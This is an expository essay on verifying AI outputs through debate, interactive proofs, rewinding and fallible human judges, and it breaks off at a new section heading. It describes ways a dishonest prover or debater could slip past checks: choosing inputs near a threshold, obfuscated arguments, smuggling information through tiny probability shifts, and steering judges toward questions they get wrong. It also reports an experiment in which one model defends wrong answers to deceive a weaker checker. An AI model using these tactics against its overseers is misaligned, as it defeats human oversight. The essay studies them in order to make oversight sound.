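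Supporters of formal specifications for the physical world point to bridges, which very rarely fall down when engineers follow the detailed design rules. If these rules were formalised, an AI system could prove that its design obeys them, which would at least guarantee that nobody had ignored a rule. Critics reply that the rules work because the engineers who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still has a fatal flaw. The gap between L(φ) and L* may therefore be harmless when an honest engineer chooses the design, but dangerous when an adversary does.

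Supporters accept that today's rules wouldn't withstand such an adversary, and see this as a reason to write better ones. They claim only that proofs can limit how likely physical failures are and how much damage they do, not that proofs can prevent them. These limits also depend on how the system is modeled. After a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024, critics noted that one can easily prove a ship won't lose power by modeling its electrical system as a circuit diagram, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. A model at the level of basic physics would include the failure but would be far too complex to use, and no level in between is obviously the right one.

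Supporters have a stronger case when the harm would arise inside a computer. Proving that a program never writes outside its reserved memory mostly requires the program and the rules of its programming language, and engineers already produce such proofs. Even these proofs depend on a model of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells it never wrote to. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it doesn't cover that attack.

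## Can human judgement define what is correct?

People can still answer questions about particular cases when nobody can write a formula. Researchers in AI debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, use these answers to define the set of true statements. They write an exact procedure for the parts of a task they can specify, and a person supplies a judgement wherever the procedure needs one.

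### A program that asks people questions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the example of training a language model to write legal contracts. Whether a passage is correct depends on human judgement, in the worst case a court's. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but it would be far too expensive to have an expert read each long draft in full to tell the model whether it was good.

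Let C be a program that goes through a contract x passage by passage. For each passage it asks "Is this correct, given these definitions?", and it outputs 1 if every answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The answers come from a human-judgement oracle O. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any question in one step, without revealing how. Writing Cᴼ(x) for the program's output when O supplies the answers, we can define

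L(C, O) = {x : Cᴼ(x) = 1}.

This set is exact. The contracts outside it are those with at least one passage that O rejects, so "for every x outside L" has a definite meaning again. For a false statement, a soundness proof can start from the rejected passage, just as it started from a wrong entry in the matrix test.

The definition treats O as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question, regardless of earlier questions. Real people are less consistent, and some change their preferences within days. But O is independent of the verifier, as L must be, since retraining a judge model doesn't change what people would say. O's answers also count as correct by definition, so if people systematically misjudge some kind of clause, their mistake becomes part of L.

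C is a specification too, and it can have a gap. For example, two passages may each be fine alone but contradict each other, and a program that queries O about one passage at a time will approve a contract that O would reject if given both together. The program could instead query O once about whether the whole contract is good, but then a person has to read the whole contract, which is what we wanted to avoid. The method is useful when people can easily answer each question but there are too many to answer them all by hand.

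Sometimes the AI system also supplies an argument w, such as a plan with a justification for each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then count x as true if Cᴼ(x, w) = 1 for some w. This is Micali's definition of truth with people in place of the checking machine. A bad plan therefore belongs to L if someone could write a justification that people would approve at every step, and a verifier that accepts the plan does not violate soundness.

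### Why the classical protocol doesn't work with people

We now want a verifier that is sound for L(C, O) but asks people far fewer questions than C does. Theorists have known for decades how to get comparable savings for ordinary computations. Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, implies that a verifier with little time can question a single untrusted prover to check any computation that needs only polynomial memory, even one that takes exponentially many steps.

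The protocol begins by turning logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1. The protocol depends on being able to put in other numbers too, such as x = 17. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree in at most 10 places. So if a prover lies about such a polynomial, checking it at a number picked at random from a million will expose the lie with probability at least 99,999 in 100,000.

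To finish the check, the verifier must calculate the value of the original formula at the numbers it picked, but it has no formula for a person's answers. A question to a person is a string of bits, so the verifier can't ask one whose first bit is 17. We could define a polynomial that agrees with O on all the real questions. For one-bit questions, if O answers a to question 0 and b to question 1, the straight line through these answers has the value 17b − 16a at 17. But calculating this value requires both answers, and for 100-bit questions it generally requires all 2¹⁰⁰.

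A theorem "relativises" if it stays true when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, because it is false for some black boxes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that a result on interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reason is that we can question people but can't write them out as circuits. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have. The requirement is a rule of thumb for tasks that involve a black box. When the whole computation is explicit, as with a matrix product, older techniques that don't relativise still work.

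No efficient protocol with a single prover can meet this requirement for every computation. Chen and colleagues credit this result to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan and explain the intuition. Suppose C asks O 10,000 questions and outputs 1 if the number of yes answers is even. A prover can reverse the output by lying about one answer. If the answers are random, the other 9,999 reveal nothing about the false one, so the verifier can detect the lie only by asking O that question. It has a 3% chance of doing so if it asks 300 of the questions, and a 50% chance if it asks 5,000.

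### Adding an opponent

Debate solves this problem by adding a second prover, which points out the lie. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. One AI system, A, argues that the answer is yes, and another, B, argues that it is no. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2018 paper showed that debates cover the same problems as IP = PSPACE, and that this result does relativise.

A simple protocol works by repeated halving. Suppose a computation takes 16,384 steps and A falsely claims that it outputs 1. A states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Since the final claim is false, either the first half or the second must contain an error, and B says which. A then states the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process until one step is left, after 14 rounds. The verifier checks this step, which takes at most one question to a person.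 The argument works for any black box O because it makes no assumption about how O arrives at its answers.

In the 2018 model, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest system might be able to win only by a brute-force search that no real system can carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which the honest side needs little more time than the computation itself takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. In one version, A writes out every step of the computation, B names one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. For a contract, A would list a verdict on every passage, B would name the passage with the wrong verdict, and a person would read only that passage, however long the contract is.

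This protocol is sound because a false result requires at least one false step, which an honest B can find by running the computation. Written out, the condition is

∀x ∉ L, ∀A\*: Pr[V accepts x after A\* debates B] ≤ s.

It resembles the original definition of soundness and still covers every dishonest A\*. But here B is one particular program, the honest opponent that follows the protocol. If A approves a disastrous clause and B objects to a harmless one, the person confirms that the harmless clause is fine, so the verifier accepts the contract.

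Supporters of debate expect training to produce an honest opponent. Developers would train A and B against each other and reward whichever wins, so B would gain by finding A's errors. The theorems partly support this plan. They show that an honest winning strategy exists and takes a feasible amount of computation, but not that training will find it. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They note that Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves said the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

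The opponent matters even more after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have human raters answer the verifier's questions only during training. People who later use the system trust A's answer unless B objects.

The theorems also apply only to reasoning that a person could check step by step, given enough time. An AI system may reach a correct answer in a way that can't be checked like this. If the honest debater has to refute an argument rather than rerun a known computation, a dishonest debater may be able to write an argument whose flaw takes exponentially long to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

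### When the judges disagree

So far O has given one answer to each question, although people often disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model O as a process that picks a person at random and asks for their answer. If three quarters of people would call a study flawed, O returns "flawed" with probability 3/4. The definition then includes the disagreement, so nobody has to decide who is right.

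The output of C is now random too. For C to define a language L, it must output 1 with probability above 2/3 for every x in L and below 1/3 for every x outside L. If C outputs 1 half the time for some contract, this condition fails. The definition therefore assumes that no input has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, much as a promise problem excludes some inputs.

In one example, a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps students learn and gives it a plan for reviewing the evidence. One step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Debater A states the probability that a person would find a given study flawed, say 3/4. The two debaters then settle the answer by a joint random draw that neither can control alone. Debater B can stop the debate at any step and challenge A's number. If B does, the verifier asks a sample of people and rules for A if the share who say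 "flawed" is close enough to 3/4.

This works only if small errors in the probabilities have a small effect on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation K-Lipschitz if changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final output by less than K times δ. They contrast two ways to summarise a yes-or-no survey, by the share of yes answers or by whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. If 1,000 people answer and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the expected share shifts by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the odd-or-even result is right only about 57% of the time, little better than chance.

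The number of human answers the verifier needs doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it grows with K² and can be enormous. When K is about 1, the verifier has to measure a share of opinion to within about 1/600, and by the protocol's formula it needs roughly 20 million answers to settle one challenge. Such proofs rarely use the smallest possible constants, but even an ordinary poll with a margin of error of 1/600 would need about 350,000 people.

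The resulting theorem guarantees that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of the theorem in Lean, so an error in the mathematics is unlikely. The theorem holds for any O, so it doesn't establish whether the people behind a particular O judge well.

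### Robust computations need only one prover

Chen and colleagues remove the opponent and restrict C instead. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They think this restriction is natural when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much.

Suppose a contract has 10,000 sentences. C queries O on whether each one is clear to an ordinary reader, and outputs 1 if at least 9,500 answers are yes. For this contract, O would answer yes for only 9,399 sentences, so the correct output is 0. Changing 100 answers would raise the total to at most 9,499, and the output would still be 0. The computation is therefore 1% robust for this contract, and a prover who claims that it outputs 1 must give more than 100 wrong answers.

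In the simplest of their protocols, the prover works out all 10,000 answers and sends the verifier a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the list. No prover with feasible computing power can later find a different list with the same fingerprint. Next, the prover shows that C outputs 1 if the answers are those on the list. Because the answers are now just data, this claim no longer involves a black box, and a standard succinct argument can prove it. Finally, the verifier picks some questions at random, the prover reveals its answers to them, and a person answers the same questions. The verifier rejects if any of the prover's answers differs from the person's.

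If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, each random check misses them with probability below 0.99. The chance that 300 checks all miss is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and with 1,000 checks it is below about 1 in 23,000. These bounds depend on ε but not on the length of the contract, so 300 checks would give the same protection for a contract of ten million sentences if the computation were still 1% robust.

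The prover's list saves a lot of work compared with an opinion poll. Without a prover, the verifier could ask about a random sample of sentences and estimate the share that are clear. But to distinguish 93.99% from 95% with a 5% chance of error in each direction, it would need to ask roughly 3,500 of the 10,000 questions. With the list, the verifier only has to find one of more than 100 wrong answers, rather than measure a share precisely.

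The same strictness means the verifier will sometimes reject an honest prover, which has to predict what people will say. If the prover is right about 99.9% of the sentences, its list has about ten wrong answers, and 300 checks will find at least one of them 26% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to catch a dishonest prover.

Robustness is harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose C first asks which country's law governs the contract, and then asks 9,999 questions about that law. A prover can lie in the first answer and then answer the rest truthfully, although they are about the wrong country's law. Chen and colleagues count this as one wrong answer, because they compare each answer with the one O would give to the question actually asked. If that one lie changes the output, the computation isn't robust.

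The protocol with the hash is an argument, so its soundness covers only provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against unlimited provers. These use interactive proofs of proximity, which only have to catch inputs that are far from correct. This is enough because robustness ensures that any list of answers supporting a false output is far from the true list. These protocols take more rounds of conversation and more work from the verifier. A further protocol needs only one question and no robustness, but it requires O to be a polynomial of low degree, so O can be a suitably encoded database but not a person.

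### Rewinding the prover

The hash is there to stop the prover from changing its list after it sees which answers the verifier requests. Guan and colleagues achieve this without cryptography. Because developers control the computer on which an AI system runs, they can save the system's state and restore it later.

Suppose the prover has worked out its list of answers but not sent it. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for answer 17, restores the saved state and asks for answer 4,203. The restored prover has no trace of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. Its reply to each question is the same as if it had written the whole list down in advance.

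Guan and colleagues prove soundness even against provers with unlimited computing power, but only if the verifier can fully rewind them. After a restore, the prover's reply must not depend on anything that happened between the save and the restore. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a system that can keep notes in a file outside the saved state. The saved state must also include the source of any random choices the prover makes. Whether the guarantee holds thus depends on how engineers set up the machine to control the prover's memory.

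Guan and colleagues ran the protocol on 50 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The oracle was a small image classifier, not a person. It took six of an image's bright pixels and classified whether they looked like a particular digit, such as a 7. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels and output the majority answer. The runs used between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ queries (256 to about 67 million), with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion.

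The verifier sent the oracle a median of about 76 questions, a number that hardly changed with the size of the computation. At the largest size, the full computation needs 840,000 times as many. The verifier took 12% as long as running the computation directly, but it saved no time on computations with fewer than about seven million questions. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

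In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues took an existing proof system for a computation with no oracle and replaced its cryptographic step with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast.

We can also infer how robust the computation in the MNIST experiment was from the low number of questions. By the formula for spot checks, 76 questions give an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ only if about 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result. If 1% were enough, the verifier would need about 2,760 questions. The typical vote must therefore have been lopsided, with roughly 80% on one side. With a vote that lopsided, the verifier hardly needed a prover, since it could have taken the majority among about 120 random sets of pixels and been wrong with a similarly tiny probability. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and what resources it needs. A prover would be more useful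 for a closer vote, or for a computation that combines its answers in a more complicated way than counting them.

### Close calls

Robustness depends on the input as well as the program. The table shows four contracts with fewer than the required 9,500 clear sentences, and the chance that a lying prover is not caught by 300 random checks.

| Clear sentences, of 10,000 | Lies needed to reach 9,500 | Chance that 300 checks find none |
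|---|---|---|
| 9,399 | 101 | 5% |
| 9,450 | 50 | 22% |
| 9,490 | 10 | 74% |
| 9,499 | 1 | 97% |

All four contracts are outside L(C, O), so ordinary soundness would require the verifier to reject each one with high probability. It does so only for the first. Robustness therefore acts as a promise, and the guarantee covers only those false statements that stay false when up to 1% of the answers change. A dishonest prover who can choose the contract will submit one like the fourth.

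Chen and colleagues require a computation to be robust for every input, so a single possible contract near the threshold excludes this C. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input being checked, so the theorem applies to many more computations. But someone then has to know that the contract being checked isn't near the threshold, and that depends on the answers the verifier wants to avoid collecting.

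For a computation that counts answers, we can instead weaken the claim. If a contract has fewer than 9,400 clear sentences, the prover must lie about more than 100 sentences to reach 9,500, so the verifier accepts with probability at most 5%. If the contract has at least 9,500 clear sentences and the prover answers correctly, the verifier always accepts. The verifier is therefore sound for "at least 94% of the sentences are clear" and complete for "at least 95% are clear". Both sets are exact, and nobody has to know in advance which contracts are close calls. If 94% is too low, we can raise the threshold in C.

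This remedy doesn't help with the original contract example, in which every passage had to be correct. If one passage in 10,000 is bad, the prover needs only one lie, and 300 checks will miss it 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Suppose 101 people judge each passage and always agree. The prover now needs 51 lies among 1,010,000 answers, or about 0.005%. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the verifier would have to ask about 59,000 questions, whereas asking one person about every passage would take only 10,000.

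Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols, and how to check work when nobody can write down C because people don't know how to do the task themselves. We do have C for the contract, and debate can deal with the single bad passage because an honest opponent will point it out. Without such an opponent, someone has to read the whole contract.

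## What if the human judges are wrong?

In the contract example, a person who reads a disputed passage can't get it wrong, because people's answers define L(C, O). The same person can easily make a mistake when comparing two entries in a timetable, because the time a talk starts doesn't depend on who reads the timetable.

People can play two roles in a proof system. A judge gives the answers that define the set of true statements, so a judge can't err. A checker helps decide whether a statement belongs to a set that something else defines, and a soundness proof needs a limit on how often the checker gets this wrong. One person can play both roles. An editor is a judge when she decides what counts as good style in her own magazine, and a checker when she marks an exam with an answer key.

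### A checker who makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what soundness means with a human checker. They start from a set S of statements in ordinary language, each of them definitely true or false, and a map v that gives each statement its truth value. The set of true statements is

L = {s ∈ S : v(s) = true}.

Neither the person nor the language model acting as prover can look up v during the review.

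The main example is a conference schedule that a language model has labelled free of conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap". She then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She repeats this with fresh random choices and rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails.

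Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one. A random check finds the conflict with probability at least 1/20, whatever the model replies, so the schedule passes one check with probability at most 0.95 and 60 checks with probability at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. With so few requirements, the organiser would do better to check all 20 once, which gives a certain answer with a third of the work. Random checks save effort only when each one has a high chance of exposing a false claim, as in Freivalds' matrix test.

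The 4.6% assumes that the organiser never slips. Let c be the lowest probability with which she carries out a check correctly, and let q be the highest probability with which a correct check passes a false claim. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong passes. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.95 and c = 0.9, this comes to 0.955. The conflicting schedule now passes 60 checks with probability up to 6.3%, so the organiser needs 66 checks to bring that below 5%.

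The soundness theorem uses a running score that starts at 1. A passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and a failed check sets it to zero. The organiser accepts the claim if the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for an error δ of 5%. If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most q̄, so a check never raises the expected score. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So the organiser accepts any false claim with probability at most δ, for any prover, including one that adapts its replies to earlier checks.

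Human mistakes do more damage to completeness, because a true claim has to pass every check. Zhang and colleagues guarantee acceptance only with the probability that no round goes wrong. If c is 0.9, that probability is below 1 in 1,000 after 66 checks. For a correct schedule to have a guaranteed 80% chance of passing 60 checks, the organiser would have to carry out each one correctly about 99.6% of the time, even if the model always supplied the right records.

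A few informative checks can avoid this problem. In another example, a person checking the product of two 20 × 20 matrices can either multiply them directly or, with the same total effort, run Freivalds' test five times. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person multiplies correctly 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could get through 6.2% of the time. Under their other assumptions, the five tests reduce this to 3.3%, which meets their 5% target, and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. But the result depends on how tiring they assume each task to be. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they first assume, its error falls to 3.4%, which also meets the target.

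### Where the error limits come from

The theorem takes q and c as given, so anyone applying it must justify them. For the schedule, q follows from the complete list and the random choice. The limit c is harder to justify because it must hold against every prover and after every possible conversation. A dishonest prover might cite accurate records but lay them out so confusingly that the organiser misreads them. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that an average success rate across people or tasks is not evidence for c. They haven't yet tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably.

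They did run simulations with language models in both roles, though without the random checks or the score. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, decided whether to accept it. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and that the defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. These failure rates cover only two ways of deceiving one checker, and another way might work much better.

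The same pair worked through 513 harder questions without any instruction to deceive. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25.0% of the right ones. So even if a checker does well on easier questions, its acceptance of an answer to a hard question can be no evidence that the answer is right.

For helpfulness, we would first need a list of requirements such that every unhelpful essay breaks at least one. A rubric would not be enough, because a useless essay can meet all its criteria, for example by repeating a correct sentence fifty times. A random check of the criteria never catches such an essay, so q = 1 and the score stays at its starting value however many checks the essay passes. We would also need c, which has no clear meaning for a criterion without an exact right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave contested judgements and creative work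 outside their guarantees.

One way to avoid relying on human judges is to replace the judgement with a measurable claim, such as "at least 70% of the pupils in this school would pass a set test on the tides after reading this explanation". Suppose we accept the claim only if nine randomly chosen pupils all pass. If the claim is false, each pupil passes with probability below 0.7, so all nine pass with probability at most about 4%. If the explanation works for 99% of pupils, all nine pass 91% of the time. This limits the error without asking anyone's opinion of the explanation. But the limit applies only to passing the test, and an explanation that drills pupils in the expected answers may teach them nothing else.

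### When the judge's answers are the standard

If no such measurement is good enough, we can go back to letting people's answers define the truth. The oracle is then correct by definition, but a developer who uses it to approve contracts or safety plans still wants the approved ones to be good. To ask whether they are, we need a notion of the right answer that doesn't depend on what people say.

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggested how debate might tolerate some human error. They assume that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. To make this precise, they need a probability distribution μ over questions. The assumption is then that a question drawn from μ gets a wrong answer with probability at most ε. The errors may be systematic, in which case asking more people doesn't remove them.

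In their protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also mark a set of questions, as long as a question drawn from μ is marked with probability at most ε. Whenever a person answers a marked question during the debate, Bob can change the answer to anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such changes.

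Suppose the assumption about people is true. Bob can then mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and replace the wrong answers with right ones. If Alice can win whatever Bob does, she can also win against this choice, so her statement would still be true if someone corrected every human mistake.

The contract has 10,000 sentences, and at least 9,500 of them must be clear. If μ is uniform over the 10,000 questions about clarity and ε is 1%, Bob can change 100 answers. Alice wins if people call 9,700 sentences clear, because Bob can reduce the total only to 9,600, but she loses if they call 9,550 clear, because he can reduce it to 9,450. When a contract is good only if every passage is correct, Bob needs to change only one answer, so Alice can't win even with a perfect contract. The protocol needs the same kind of robustness as the methods with one prover, but here it protects against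 people's errors as well as the prover's lies.

Bob's set of marked questions is usually far too large to write down. UK AISI proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, asking it about each question as it comes up, and rewinding it after each answer. The verifier also draws random questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many. Cliff still has to work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, and the researchers weren't sure how to avoid this.

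### Which questions should count?

The choice of μ can make the assumption about people either easy to believe or useful. One option is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. Suppose people err on one in 1,000 of these questions, always about an obscure kind of penalty clause. A debater who benefits from these errors will steer every debate towards those clauses. People may then answer most of the debate's questions wrongly, even though their error rate on μ is still 0.1%.

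μ could instead be the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask people. Developers can observe this distribution by running debates, and it is the one that matters for the outcome. But the questions may be strange, so experience with ordinary questions is little evidence that people answer these well. Retraining the debaters would also change μ, so the developers would have to justify ε again.

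A comment on the post raises a related worry about broad distributions. In its example, the oracle answers questions about whether computer programs eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. The same could happen to our contract if μ covered every question that people answer in a year. The rule doesn't give Bob too much power here, because an error rate of 0.1% over all those questions is compatible with people being wrong about everything in this contract.

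Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers. The reply was that we can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time. If experts review 300 random questions from μ and never disagree with the original answers, we can be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 1% of such questions. This limits how many errors could come from carelessness or lack of expertise, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the experts share with everyone else.

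The reply also suggested choosing ε so that the system stays competitive. Developers would raise ε until the system stops making progress on the tasks they care about, then lower it a little. The reply conceded that this "isn't amazing". It gives the largest margin for error that still lets the system make progress, but people's actual error rate may be larger.

### The same question can get different answers

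The oracle O is a fixed function of the question z, but a real person's answer also depends on the question's wording, their prior beliefs, and what they have just read.

We could restore the fixed function by including this background h in the question and writing O(z, h) instead of O(z). But the program C that defines the true statements must then specify h. If the debaters write what people read before answering, they influence which answers define the truth, and L is no longer independent of the prover. If C requires a neutral presentation, someone has to decide what is neutral, and people who answer after a heated debate become checkers who can err, because their answers may differ from those that define L.

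Debaters can influence what people read without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can establish that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The verdict is correct, so soundness holds. But if the same people later judge whether to keep the maintenance company, the first debate could affect their answers.

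Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this in the protocol where debater A reports the probability of each answer and debater B can challenge the report. For a computation in which small errors have little effect on the result (K = 1), B challenges a report only if it differs from B's own estimate by at least 1/300. A can therefore shift each report by, say, 1/2,500, upwards if some hidden fact is true and downwards if it is false. This changes A's chance of winning by less than 1.4 percentage points. But the shifts affect the answers the debate generates, so the transcript contains information about the hidden fact, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. With such small shifts, revealing much would take something like millions of rounds.

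Letting B complain about a persistent drift partly fixes this. The verifier averages A's deviations over the most recent rounds, so random errors tend to cancel out and small shifts in one direction become visible. By the paper's formula, a window of about 280 rounds is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,500. A then wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest A still wins with probability at least 3/5. The verifier has to do more work, and smaller shifts still go unnoticed. The theorems also measure only how much information the transcript contains, not whether readers would notice it or change their minds.

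### What people believe before they judge

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge a model they know to be usually right. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, talked to an early OpenAI language model, and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

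Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which did not significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others). In an exploratory analysis, these participants did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so some of the benefit may have come from greater scepticism, which lowers accuracy when the model is right.

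This experiment also shows how much an error rate depends on the choice of questions. Over all the questions, participants gave a wrong final answer 29% of the time. On the question that the model got wrong, 120 of the 192 participants (62.5%) answered wrongly. For 20 of the 72 who answered correctly, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. A prover that raised only questions on which it could mislead people would face judges who err much more often than their average score suggests.

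More information doesn't necessarily correct the bias. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The team also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people and a model together outperformed either alone. Some of that success probably came from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

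Debate did better in a larger experiment from October 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

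The table shows the share of correct choices. In the voting condition, the researchers combined the answers of several people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to confident answers.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements with debate were statistically significant. However, they look larger because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, and a single judge's 57.6% is not far above that. Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Letting groups of people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2%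 after it.

A modest improvement in judges' accuracy can matter if it moves them past 50%. Suppose 101 people judge independently and every question is equally hard. If each person is right with probability 41.3%, the majority is right only about 4% of the time, but raising that probability to 57.6% makes the majority right about 94% of the time. Real judges share misconceptions, and some questions mislead nearly everyone, so a majority vote would help less than this.

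Language models were less reliable judges. When they judged without instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. So developers who replace human judges with models to save money can't assume that the human result will still hold.

The questions were deliberately unfamiliar, so these error rates don't estimate ε for ordinary questions. The debaters also had to defend statements the researchers had written. Carro and colleagues point out that this tests the average case, whereas a debater free to choose its claims could look for the ones people find hardest to judge.

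### Can smaller questions fix the problem?

Debate reduces a difficult judgement, such as whether a whole contract is good, to easier ones about single passages. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this will be enough for deciding from a large body of research whether a new AI system is safe to deploy.

A fuzzy task is "hard-to-supervise" if people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Many parts of safety research are hard to supervise, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about behaviour in the real world. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in safety research they could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

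When the work is broken into smaller questions, reviewers still have to combine the answers. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that a system is safe. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the assumption that the system can't tell when researchers are testing it, and would give the wrong answer if that assumption were false. If there is a 5% chance that it is false, there is at least a 5% chance that all ten are wrong. Reviewers could judge each experiment's uncertainty correctly and still be far too confident overall. Estimating how much the experiments depend on each other is also a fuzzy judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods offer no good solution to this problem.

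In the contract example, C states exactly how to combine the answers, so this difficulty doesn't arise. Nobody has a comparable program for assessing safety research. There is also some evidence that splitting an argument can make judgement worse. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

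Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples but don't measure how often such errors would survive review. Researchers could test the argument on collections of studies whose correct overall conclusion is known. They could plant a flawed assumption shared by all the studies in some collections, then ask reviewers to assess each collection through small questions. It would count against the argument if reviewers reliably found the shared flaw, or if their stated confidence matched how often they were right. The AI system that chooses and presents the studies should try to mislead the reviewers, because success with a cooperative system wouldn't test the worst case.

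## Can a verifier learn the standard from examples?

A teacher who can't define a good proof may still be able to grade hundreds of proofs. A program could learn from the graded proofs, and then nobody would have to write the standard down or judge every new proof by hand. We can use learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a program needs to learn, to work out what it would take for such a verifier to be sound.

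*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this question for reasoning in ordinary language, such as the steps a language model writes before its final answer. It defines verification without formally specifying what makes a step valid.

### Learning to check one step at a time

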